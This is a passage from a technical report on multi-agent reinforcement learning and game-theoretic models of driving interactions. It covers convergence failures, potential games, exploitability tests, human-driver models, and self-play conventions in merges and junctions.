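If each car can see which of them is nearer the merge point, the network can learn one probability for the nearer car and another for the farther one. These two probabilities have the same gradients as the separate policies, so the mixed equilibrium becomes unstable again and learning moves to a convention.

The convention could be that the nearer car goes first or that the farther one does, since both are equilibria. A small difference in utilities can determine which one the cars learn. If going first is worth 3.5 to the nearer car and still 3 to the farther one, and both start with the same probability of going, learning in small steps ends with the nearer car going first, whatever that probability is.

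The cue can also be artificial, such as an ID assigned to each agent. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can represent a different policy for each agent if every observation includes the agent's identity. This works in a simulator, but vehicles that meet on a real road have no agreed numbering.

Without a cue or randomness, the two cars always act alike, and the updates change them both in the same way. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes this as a trap that holds learners in symmetric equilibria. Cars merging in a driving simulator can escape it because the merge takes many time steps. If the policy draws its actions at random, one car may accelerate slightly more than the other, and both can see the difference at the next step. A single simultaneous choice is therefore the hardest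 case for a shared policy.

### When learning goes in circles

Learning in small steps can reach an equilibrium in some games where best responses fail to. In the second speed-matching game, for example, the drivers converge to the equilibrium if each keeps adjusting its speed slightly in the direction that lowers its own cost.

In other games, learning goes in circles even when the steps are small. For example, a racing driver (the follower) wants to pass on the side that the driver ahead (the leader) leaves open. A successful pass is worth 1 to the follower and −1 to the leader, and a successful block reverses the signs. When the leader mostly blocks the left, the follower learns to pass on the right. The leader then learns to block the right, so the follower returns to the left. When both learn simultaneously, they circle around the mixed equilibrium. With a step size of 0.05, their distance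 from it grows by about 2 per cent per update until one of them always picks the same side, and the cycling continues from there.

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the kind that iLQGames solves at each step. It proves that every stationary point of these games is a Nash equilibrium if the starting states vary enough. Yet learning may never reach one. If the equilibrium is a saddle point of the learning process, as in the merge with separate policies, learners that start at random almost surely avoid it, even if they start very close.

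Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with random dynamics to see how common this is, using 1,000 games for each setting of the costs and controls. Between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had such an equilibrium, depending on the setting. In two of the games that did, they started both players near the equilibrium and let them learn. The policies moved away and settled into a repeating cycle, and their average over time did not match the equilibrium either.

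These percentages come from random games in which both players act on one shared state, whereas in traffic each car mostly controls its own motion. The study also found no failures across one range of settings, so the outcome depends heavily on the structure of the game. Still, it shows that learning can fail to converge even when a game has no false stopping points.

### Why no method always works

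A different learning rule could fix some of these failures, but probably not all of them. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and no future, so finding an equilibrium of a Markov game is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, the complexity class that also limits equilibrium solvers. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium from every state is no harder than that, so the problem is PPAD-complete.

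Finding an equilibrium remains hard even in very simple games. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves this for two players who take turns, with a discount factor of one half and a fixed margin of error. The result covers stationary policies, which depend on the current state and not on the time. Trained driving networks are usually stationary policies. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) later gave a simpler proof.

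One possible way around the difficulty is to settle for a weaker equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal assigns each player an action, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. In the merge, a traffic light could provide this signal. If it sends the ramp car first half the time and the main-road car first the other half, each driver's expected payoff is 2, compared with 0.21 in the mixed equilibrium.

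Stationary versions of this equilibrium are also hard to compute. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves this even for two players with two actions each, when only one player affects the next state. If the policies can change over time, a decentralised algorithm can learn such an equilibrium efficiently. But as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, the players still need the shared random signal when they act, and two drivers who don't know each other don't have one at an unsignalled merge.

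These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every Markov game, if PPAD is as hard as computer scientists believe. Driving games may belong to an easier group.

### Markov potential games

The best-known easier group is Markov potential games, which extend potential games from single choices to policies. A Markov game belongs to this group if there is one function $\Phi$ such that, from every starting state,

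$$\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and all policies. Each car's gradient is then also a gradient of $\Phi$, so cars that learn independently are all climbing the same hill. In the merge, $\Phi=3p+3q-14pq$. It equals 3 at both pure equilibria and about 0.64 at the mixed one, which is a saddle.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium without randomisation, and that independent learners with tabular policies reach an ε-equilibrium. The number of updates grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the learners know their gradients exactly, and with $1/\varepsilon^6$ if they estimate them from experience. Halving the permitted error therefore takes up to 4 times as many updates in the first case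 and 64 times as many in the second. The bound for exact gradients also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is 10 billion for a discount factor of 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learners eventually reach an ε-equilibrium, but it is of little use for estimating how long a driving simulation would take.

A game with several states can lack a potential even when the rewards in each state have one. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two players and two states. Player A receives 2 in the first state and player B receives 2 in the second, whatever they do. Because actions don't affect the immediate rewards, each state is a potential game. But the state changes if the players choose different actions and otherwise stays the same. Each player prefers a different state, so if one player's action is predictable, the other can choose the action that leads to its own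 preferred state. The whole game has no equilibrium without randomisation, and so no potential. Two racing drivers who each want to be ahead are in a similar position.

### A nine-car merge

Yan and Liu set out conditions under which a driving game is a Markov potential game:

- each car's next state depends only on its own state and action, as in the kinematic bicycle model;
- each car's reward is a sum of own terms, such as comfort, and pairwise terms, such as the risk of a collision;
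- each pairwise term has the same value for both cars.

They build the potential from these terms as for ordinary potential games, and train one shared network to maximise it over 30 seconds of driving. In the Go-or-Yield merge, the same method would maximise $6p-14p^2$ and arrive at $p = 3/14$, the same result as learning on each car's own return. However, their network can distinguish the cars because its input includes each car's lane and an identifying number.

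They then compared this policy with their single-agent policy, trained among "reactive" cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Each policy drove 500 random merges in each of three kinds of traffic. Collision counts are averages over five training runs.

| Other cars | Training | Collisions in 500 | Speed (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARL policy | MARL | 0 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 0.50 |
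| MARL policy | Alone | 0 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 3.01 |
| Reactive | MARL | 0 | 5.7 | 13.6 | 0.58 |
| Reactive | Alone | 0 | 9.7 | 14.8 | 2.98 |
| Constant speed | MARL | 15.4 | 1.8 | 25.8 | 0.22 |
| Constant speed | Alone | 15.6 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 0.67 |

The MARL policy drove more smoothly throughout, but among reactive cars it was slower and kept slightly less distance. An equilibrium policy may do worse among such cars than a policy trained specifically for them, because it is a best response only to the other equilibrium policies. Among constant-speed cars, both policies merged every time they avoided a crash, but they averaged about 2 metres per second, which means they mostly waited.

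In a larger comparison, *DriveZero* (2026) found no clear advantage to training with several learners. It trained one policy with a single learning car and several by self-play, in which the policy also drove up to ten other cars. The self-play policies averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six driving tests, comparable to the single-car policy, despite training for twice as many updates.

### Does the proof cover the trained policy?

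Two steps in Yan and Liu's argument need stronger assumptions than their theorem states. The first involves the weights. The theorem allows car $i$ to multiply its term for car $j$ by any number $\beta_{ij}$, but the potential contains only one weight per pair. When the car whose weight is missing changes its policy, the change in the potential does not match the change in that car's payoff. The proof therefore needs $\beta_{ij}=\beta_{ji}$. Rescaling can fix some unequal weights, as in a weighted potential game, but not weights of opposite sign. The merge meets this condition if all nine cars use the same weights.

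The other, more serious problem is that the proof assumes the other cars' trajectories stay the same when one car changes its policy. Although the cars' dynamics are separate, the trained network's inputs include the distance and relative speed of the cars directly ahead and behind. When a car starts to brake, its follower's inputs change, and therefore so do the follower's actions. Yan and Liu also limit the accelerations available to a main-road car according to its distance from its neighbours, so one car's choices can affect another's path that way too.

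Two cars are enough to show why this matters. A leader either brakes or keeps its speed, and a follower then does the same after seeing the leader's choice. Braking costs a car 1 in comfort, and there are no interaction terms at all. The game meets all of Yan and Liu's conditions. Now let the cars change policies one at a time:

1. At the start, the leader keeps its speed, and the follower's policy is to brake whenever the leader brakes.
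2. The leader switches to braking and loses 1. The follower now brakes too.
3. The follower switches to never braking and gains 1.
4. The leader switches back to keeping its speed and gains 1.
5. The follower switches back to its original policy and gains nothing, because the leader is not braking.

The cars are back where they started, but the gains and losses add up to 1. They would add up to 0 if the game had a potential, so it has none. *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses the same closed-path test to show that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not a Markov potential game.

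Learning would still work in this example, since braking never benefits a car. It may fail if we add a step before the Go-or-Yield merge in which each car moves to the left or right side of its own lane, without directly affecting its utility. Suppose their policies for the merge are that the ramp car goes if both cars chose the same side, and the main-road car goes if they chose different sides. Whichever car is about to yield can then gain 2 by changing sides, after which the other can do the same. The cars can keep switching forever, with each switch benefiting the car that makes it. The utilities of the merge also fit Yan and Liu's form, because each car gets 2 for going and both share a term worth 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if neither does and −12 if both do. The convention is contrived, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

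*On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related conclusion for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When two players react to one shared state, the game has a potential only if their costs are the same at every step after the first. The paper corrects two earlier papers that had missed this condition. Open-loop strategies need a weaker condition. If each player has its own dynamics and reacts only to its own state, symmetric weights are enough, as in the paper's example of vehicles that hold a formation.

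Yan and Liu's proof covers the same setting, in which cars do not react to one another. A car in traffic has to react, so the proof does not show that their trained policy is an equilibrium. The policy may still be close to one. Their training curves level off, but that shows only that learning slowed down.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Since theory doesn't settle the matter, the direct approach is to measure exploitability. For a trained driving policy, the procedure is:

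1. Freeze the policy and let it drive every car except one.
2. Train a new policy for that car with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, which works because the other cars no longer change.
3. Run the new policy and the original one in the same fresh scenes and compare the car's average return.

Suppose both cars in the merge go with probability 0.3. Each car's expected payoff is $3-13\times0.3=-0.9$ from going and 0.3 from yielding, so its average payoff is −0.06. If one car switched to always yielding while the other kept its policy, it would gain 0.36, which is the exploitability.

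Training gives only a lower bound on this number, because the new policy may not be a best response. If training stops while the learner still goes 10 per cent of the time, the learner earns 0.18 and the measured gain is 0.24. A small measured gain can mean either that the policy is close to an equilibrium or that the learner was weak. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) warns that reinforcement learning may never reach a best response. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports its results for the board game Diplomacy as lower bounds, and gives the best result from several kinds of opponent.

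*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) ran such a test by training new opponents against frozen versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1 unit per round against a version with only 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. Solly had therefore become harder to exploit but could still be exploited.

*α-RACER* (2024) tested a racing planner that learns an approximate potential. At different moments in a race, one car could improve its expected result by at most 3 per cent of the range of possible values if it alone changed its policy. The test compared only policies from the planner's own adjustable family, so a different style of driving might gain more.

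No study of ordinary road traffic seems to have trained a best responder against a frozen self-play policy and published how much it gained. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close while trying to improve such a policy. After 100 billion training steps, most of the policy's remaining failures were timeouts, in which a car kept yielding or got stuck. The researchers returned to a moment before each failure and let that car try again in up to five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars kept their policies and reacted. They kept a retry only if the car reached its goal, no other vehicle had a new or earlier accident, and the retry succeeded again when rerun with new random draws.

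In each successful retry, one car did better by changing its behaviour alone. This should not happen systematically at an equilibrium if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. Training on these cases improved the policy's scores in all eight kinds of test traffic, and took 1 per cent as many steps as the original training. Wei and colleagues saw the failures before choosing which moments to retry from, and they judged success by whether the car arrived, not by its full return. Their results therefore show a weakness in the policy but do not measure its exploitability.

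## Do human drivers behave as equilibrium models and self-play policies do?

Equilibrium models predict fairly well how human drivers choose between broad manoeuvres, such as waiting or turning, provided the models allow for drivers' mistakes. Policies trained only by self-play can differ more from human drivers, because they may settle on their own rules about who goes first. Evidence on the models comes from recorded traffic, but evidence on the policies comes almost entirely from simulation.

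### Equilibrium models of merging

*A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) treats a merge as a game between two drivers who each forecast the other's action. Main-road drivers often move over a lane to make room, but many earlier studies considered only how main-road traffic affects the merging car. Kita applied the game to videotapes of traffic at on-ramps. The *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on the project describes an extension that also covers when and where along the merging section drivers merge or move over. Explaining recorded merges with such a game is easier than predicting new ones.

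Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* describes merging as a game with mixed strategies. In the mixed equilibrium of the Go-or-Yield merge, the main-road driver's probability of going, $q$, has to make the ramp driver indifferent between going and yielding, so it depends on the ramp driver's utilities. Suppose the ramp is about to end, and going first is worth 6 to the ramp driver instead of 3. Going is then worth $6-16q$ and yielding is worth $q$, so $q$ rises from 21 to 35 per cent, while the ramp driver's own probability of going stays at 21 per cent. The ramp driver's urgency makes the main-road driver less likely to yield, which few people would expect on a real ramp.

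Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a similar merging game with two actions, yielding and not yielding. Both drivers' rewards depend on the gap between their cars. The main-road driver's reward also depends on speed, and the ramp driver's on the room ahead. They estimated the weights from human driving with inverse reinforcement learning and let them vary with the traffic. The model agreed with the human drivers 82 per cent of the time on average across 188 interactions, and 73 per cent of the time in tests with a real vehicle. These figures are hard to judge because, with only two actions, always guessing the same one scores well if most drivers do the same thing.

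### Drivers who reason a few steps ahead

Level-k models drop the assumption that drivers foresee each other's choices correctly. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without thinking about other drivers' goals. A level-1 driver chooses a best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses a best response to level-1 drivers, and so on.

The level-k predictions for the Go-or-Yield merge depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about level-0 drivers. If level-0 drivers pick the action with the best possible outcome, a rule called maxmax, they go, because going could give them a payoff of 3. Level-1 drivers then yield, and level-2 drivers go. If level-0 drivers instead pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maxmin, they yield, and the choices at every higher level reverse too.

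Level-k drivers can be wrong about each other, unlike players in an equilibrium. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) models every driver as level 1, so each wrongly expects the others to be level 0. *Act to Reason* (2021) combines level-k reasoning with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Its simulated drivers merge on a model of a Californian motorway and can change level as the traffic around them changes.

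Quantal response drops a different assumption, that drivers always choose their best action. A driver chooses action $a$, with utility $u(a)$, with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a')}},$$

where the precision $\lambda$ sets how reliably the driver picks the better option. If going is worth 1.7 to the ramp driver and yielding 0.1, a driver with $\lambda=0$ chooses at random, while one with $\lambda=1$ goes 83 per cent of the time and one with $\lambda=5$ almost always goes. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones.

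Quantal level-k models combine limited depth of reasoning with random errors in choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, every driver makes such errors and correctly allows for the other drivers' errors. If both drivers in the merge have $\lambda=1$ and behave alike, each goes about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Arbis and Dixit (2019) used this kind of equilibrium to model lane changes, with the errors representing drivers' misperceptions.

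### Which models predict drivers at a junction?

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models on drone footage of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. Each second, the models define a new game between a turning car and the vehicles that might get in its way. Each driver chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or making the turn, and then a five-second trajectory to carry it out.

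The models belong to three families:

- level-0 drivers only, who use maxmax or maxmin;
- a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, which came out at about half of each;
- a pure Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, in which drivers sometimes depart from the equilibrium manoeuvre, but less often when the departure would cost them more.

To test prediction, Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted each model to a random three quarters of the data and calculated how probable it made the manoeuvres in the remaining quarter. They repeated this 30 times. The Nash models predicted the held-out manoeuvres better than the other two families, except for the one that represented each manoeuvre by a single typical trajectory, which predicted worst of all 25 models. The equilibrium models did well only when the simulated drivers considered several ways others might carry out a manoeuvre.

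Sarkar and Czarnecki's study is the clearest held-out comparison of Nash and level-k driver models in this report, but it covers one junction in midday traffic. The games restart every second, so a random split can put successive moments of the same car's turn in both the fitting and the test data, which would make the test easier than predicting new drivers. The study also found that accuracy varied more between situations, such as red and green lights, than between models. For aggressive manoeuvres, a level-0 model fitted best on average.

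The Nash models also do not predict which equilibrium drivers choose. They measure a driver's error against whichever equilibrium makes that error smallest. In the Go-or-Yield merge, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to the other, so neither counts as an error and the model gives each a probability of one half. The good predictions must therefore come mostly from situations with one obvious equilibrium, such as when a gap in traffic is plainly too short.

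*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) compared more models on 1,678 games between a turning car and oncoming traffic, recorded in Canada and Germany. In the models, each driver has a safety threshold between −1 and 1, below which the driver cares only about safety. A model matched a game if some pair of thresholds made the observed behaviour part of the model's solution. The table shows the percentage of games each model matched.

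| Model | Left turns, Canada (1,103) | Right turns, Canada (311) | Left turns, Germany (187) | Right turns, Germany (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait if waiting is safe enough, otherwise go | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Equilibrium, or any choice that is safe enough | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Level-1 response to simple rules | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Quantal level-k ($\lambda=1$) | 18 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Equilibrium manoeuvre, inexact trajectory | 30 | 45 | 22 | 27 |

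The simplest rule, which involves no reasoning about the other driver's goals, matched the most games. Sarkar and colleagues point out that most drivers turning left or right give way to oncoming traffic anyway, so a model can score well here just by predicting that drivers will follow the right of way.

The table shows how well each model can fit the observed behaviour, not how well it predicts it, because the thresholds can vary from game to game. The second model, an equilibrium with some tolerance, matched behaviour using average thresholds between −0.84 and −0.94, which describe drivers who accept almost any risk. Lower thresholds also let more actions count as matches. The test for the quantal model was stricter, since a match required it to give the observed behaviour a probability of at least one half. Sarkar and colleagues preferred the level-1 model to the tolerant equilibrium because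 it matched behaviour using more believable thresholds.

### Drivers who care about one another

Drivers may also depart from a model because they value something it leaves out, such as the other driver's convenience. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added this to the game with a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. If $r_i$ is driver $i$'s own reward and $r_j$ the other driver's, driver $i$ maximises

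$$u_i=\cos(\varphi_i)\,r_i+\sin(\varphi_i)\,r_j.$$

The angle $\varphi_i$ represents a driver's social value orientation. A driver with $\varphi_i=0$ is selfish, and one with an angle of 45 degrees weighs their own reward and others' rewards equally. The method estimates each driver's angle from their movements and computes the Nash equilibrium of the game with the resulting utilities. On recorded motorway traffic, including social value orientation reduced the error in predicting a car's behaviour by 25 per cent.

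In the speed-matching game, two drivers who both have an angle of 45 degrees each minimise the total cost, so they settle at 24 and 26 metres per second instead of the 23.3 and 26.7 that selfish drivers reach.

Courtesy does not settle who goes first, however. If both drivers in the Go-or-Yield merge weigh the two utilities equally, neither prefers one order over the other, and both orders are still equilibria. The angle can also reflect causes other than courtesy, since a driver who slows down near a ramp may be cautious or distracted. So although the extra parameter improves predictions, it may not measure altruism.

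### Conventions that self-play policies invent

Self-play policies learn who should go first by driving with copies of themselves, and they may settle on an order that no traffic law contains. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from the University of Tartu, shows this in a test. The researchers trained policies on a map of Tartu, using varied rewards similar to Gigaflow's and no human driving data. They then set up 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and a car coming from a side road with a stop line, where the two would have collided if both had kept a constant speed.

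There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 37 of the 63 conflicts (59 per cent), which is consistent with the main road having no effect on who yields. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The reward contained no penalty for crossing a stop line without yielding, so training did little to teach the policy what the line means.

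The policy also treated pedestrians unusually. At crossings, it stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at the roadside. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove behind them in 71 per cent of cases, drove in front of them in 15 per cent and stopped in 14 per cent. In training, the pedestrians had followed fixed paths whatever the cars did.

In the CARLA simulator, the two Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, they collided in 2.2 and 4.3 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Some failures came from differences between simulators, and others from omissions in the reward. In 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. In 14 per cent of 117 stop-sign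 violations, it failed to stop and created a danger. It also got stuck when it overtook a vehicle and met an oncoming car, because both braked and neither made way.

Each Tartu network had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. Scale may explain part of the gap, although larger networks did little better in preliminary runs. Scale doesn't readily explain why the main-road car so often yielded. Either car can go first without a collision, and the reward doesn't favour either order, so more training could make the cars better at following their own convention without bringing that convention closer to the law.

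Drivers who follow different equilibria of the Go-or-Yield merge can crash, and self-play can produce drivers who differ in this way. Suppose one population has learned that the ramp car yields and another that it goes first. Within each population, the two drivers' payoffs average 2, and neither policy is exploitable. When drivers from different populations meet, either both yield and get 0 or both go and get −10, so the average payoff falls to −5. Testing a policy only against copies of itself cannot reveal this problem.

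In practice the cars would see each other coming and might brake in time. The Tartu tests did not include human drivers, so they don't show how often a person on the main road would come into conflict with the policy. But Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) cite the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, where self-play programs also developed conventions that worked badly with people.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

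Cornelisse and colleagues tried to steer self-play towards human conventions with very little human data. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a small network, the anchor, to imitate human drivers. For the half-hour version, they used 200 nine-second recordings of the car that collected the data, with an expert human at the wheel.
2. They freeze the anchor and train a new policy by self-play with PPO. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and the policy pays a penalty for straying from the anchor.

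The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If $\tau$ is the anchor and $\pi$ the policy, the penalty in a situation with observation $o$ is

$$0.075\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}.$$

Suppose the anchor yields 90 per cent of the time in some situation and otherwise goes. If the policy yields half the time, the sum is 0.37. If it yields only 1 per cent of the time, the sum is 3.8. The penalty is small for moderate differences but large when the policy almost never does something that people usually do.

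Training covered about 63 years of driving and took 15 hours on one GPU. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. Either copies of the policy drove every car, or the policy drove one car while the others replayed recorded human paths. They also selected the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths and added a version in which the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives percentages. A collision is "at fault" if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

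| Test | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself: collisions | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Replayed humans: all collisions | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Replayed humans: at-fault collisions | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Replayed humans: left the road | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 hard scenes, replayed humans: at-fault collisions | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 200 hard scenes, reactive cars: at-fault collisions | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The policy without human data rarely collided when it drove among copies of itself. Among replayed human drivers, it caused three times as many collisions as the policy anchored to human data. Its collisions were also more severe, with about 23 per cent changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 per cent for the anchored policy. The share of runs in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road was still nearly the same, at 0.967 without human data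 and 0.968 with it, because the anchored policy left the road more often.

On its own, the anchor completed only 37 per cent of the replayed scenes without a failure, but it may not have needed to drive well. In the merge with two separate learners, a small difference at the start decided which car went first, so a light push towards human behaviour may be enough to select a convention while self-play teaches the driving skills. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the anchor improves the policy.

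Part of the improvement may come from slower driving rather than from learning human conventions. The policy trained without human data drove faster, and its episodes lasted 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 with the anchor. Its position differed from the human driver's by an average of 13.3 metres along the route, but only 2.4 metres to the side. The sparse reward and the discount factor encourage fast driving, and a reward for comfort or a preferred speed might slow the policy without any human data. The half-hour figure also understates how much recorded data was used, because training took its roads, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes.

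### Cars that cannot react

As in Yan and Liu's test on recorded merges, the replayed cars could not react. A human driver might have braked or moved over, so some of the collisions would not have happened on a real road. The test therefore favours policies that never rely on others to make room. Rahmani and colleagues criticise traffic simulators more generally for often replaying recordings or using simple rules, and so missing much of how drivers interact.

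The results from the 200 hard scenes suggest that this matters. The anchor reduced at-fault collisions by 2.3 percentage points with replayed cars and by 1.0 point with reactive cars, and the second reduction is less than twice the statistical uncertainty. The reactive cars are not a good substitute for people either, since they never steer away from the centre of their lane.

Replay can also distort the comparison in the other direction, because a slower car is more likely to be hit from behind by a replayed car, a collision that a real driver would usually avoid. Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6 per cent for the policy without human data and 1.3 per cent for the anchored one.

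Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly among replayed humans, without self-play. These caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, fewer than any of the self-play policies. But when copies of them drove all the cars, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. A policy can therefore do very well in the replay test by learning to avoid cars that never respond, yet be worse at dealing with responsive ones.

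### A larger human model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a network of about 3.2 million parameters trained on a large collection of human driving. While the policy trains, the anchor takes the whole scene as input and gives the probability of each action for each car. The policy has about 65,000 parameters and takes only its own car's surroundings as input.

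SPACeR reverses the divergence, so it averages over the policy's actions instead of the anchor's. This discourages actions that people would not take. In the example where people yield 90 per cent of the time, a policy that always yields gets a penalty of only 0.1 before weighting. The penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues used would be infinite, because it discourages dropping any action that people do take.

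Chang and colleagues measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated and recorded driving on speed, distance to other vehicles and use of the road. SPACeR scored 0.741, plain self-play 0.710, and the strongest imitation model 0.766. Even with an anchor that scored only 0.636, the SPACeR policy reached 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues found a similar effect in their tests, where half an hour of data raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725 and more data did not raise it further.

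People may not be able to share a road with a policy that scores well for realism. The benchmark score depends on how closely a policy matches what one driver happened to do. In one of the SPACeR scenes, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the simulated car drove safely straight on, and the simulated car received a lower score for its use of the road. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of the replayed scenes, more than twice the rate of the policy anchored to half an hour of data.

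## When is it better to solve the game, to learn a policy, or to combine the two?

Solving the game suits scenes with a few cars whose utilities the designer knows or may want to change. Learning a policy suits dense traffic, limited observation and decisions that leave no time to solve the game. Methods that combine the two beat both solver-based and purely learned opponents in two racing studies, and beat a game solver in a third, though the people who built each method also ran the races.

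### Trial and error or analysis?

According to Rahmani and colleagues, MARL learns by trial and error, while game models compute or approximate equilibria analytically, without much simulated experience. That description fits the speed-matching game, which can be solved with two linear equations. Once cars steer and avoid collisions, solvers also have to start from a guess and correct it repeatedly, and each round of iLQGames begins with a simulation. Solvers need less experience than learners mainly because they use the derivatives of the costs and dynamics to determine which way to correct a plan.

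Both approaches also start from the same Markov game. Rahmani and colleagues discuss MARL and game models separately, and warn for both that a small change in the reward weights can produce quite different behaviour.

Some forms of self-play are close to iterative best response. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes the standard form, in which one agent trains against a fixed copy of itself. When training converges, the new version replaces the copy and the next round begins. Each round therefore produces an approximate best response to the previous version.

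This loop can cycle just as best responses do. In the Go-or-Yield merge, the best response to a policy that always yields is to go, and the best response to that is to yield, so the versions alternate forever. If each new version instead responds to a random pick from all the earlier ones, it goes only if fewer than 3 in 14 of them went. Starting from a version that yields, the second, sixth and eleventh versions go and the others among the first twelve yield. The share of versions that go approaches 3/14, the probability of going in the mixed equilibrium, although each version always goes or always yields.

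The Formula 1 study similarly changes the standard loop. It ranks agents and ends training when the learner can no longer improve against any of the top few, which is close to a test of exploitability. Gigaflow updates every copy of the policy in each training cycle, so its cars never finish learning a best response to any opponent.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents from one training run raced each other without collisions because they had adapted to one another. When every racer ran a copy of the same policy, they completed only about 60 per cent of races. Training against a league of different opponents made the policies much more robust.

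### Model, target and timing

The contrast between trial-and-error learning and analysis combines three choices that a designer can make separately: whether the method uses a model of the game or only samples from it, whether it aims at an equilibrium, and whether it computes before or during the drive.

ALGAMES needs formulas for the dynamics and costs, while Q-learning needs only states and rewards. But some solvers also use samples. The particle swarm planner of Naidja and colleagues uses no gradients, and one racing planner tested in *SGTP* (2026) runs iterative best response by sampling control sequences and weighting them by performance. Learning from samples also takes modeling work, since someone has to program the simulator and the reward.

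A solver searches for plans that meet the conditions for an equilibrium, though it sometimes accepts a saddle point. MARL training objectives usually include no such condition. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes policies that are best responses to one another as the ideal outcome, but the usual update only raises each car's reward against the current traffic. Yan and Liu show that a designer can bring this update closer to that ideal by choosing rewards that form a potential game.

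In *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020), Dai, Xu and colleagues at the carmaker Ford treat the timing of the computation as the main difference between reinforcement learning and their own method. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in advance and reuses it in similar situations, while their method uses best responses to solve for an equilibrium in the situation at hand. They expected trained policies to generalise badly. Gigaflow's later success in three unfamiliar simulators weakens that argument, although the Tartu policies did much worse in the same kind of test.

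Computing during the drive also has drawbacks. Dai and colleagues found that the equilibrium took too much computation, and they proposed a method that needs less, in which each car looks a limited distance ahead and keeps adapting. In a simulation of two vehicles approaching a barrier on a two-lane highway, both methods produced similar merging and yielding. The cars also keep moving while the solver runs. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 2.7 metres in the 89 milliseconds that ALGAMES needed for a three-car merge, and about 26 metres in the 860 milliseconds it needed for four cars.

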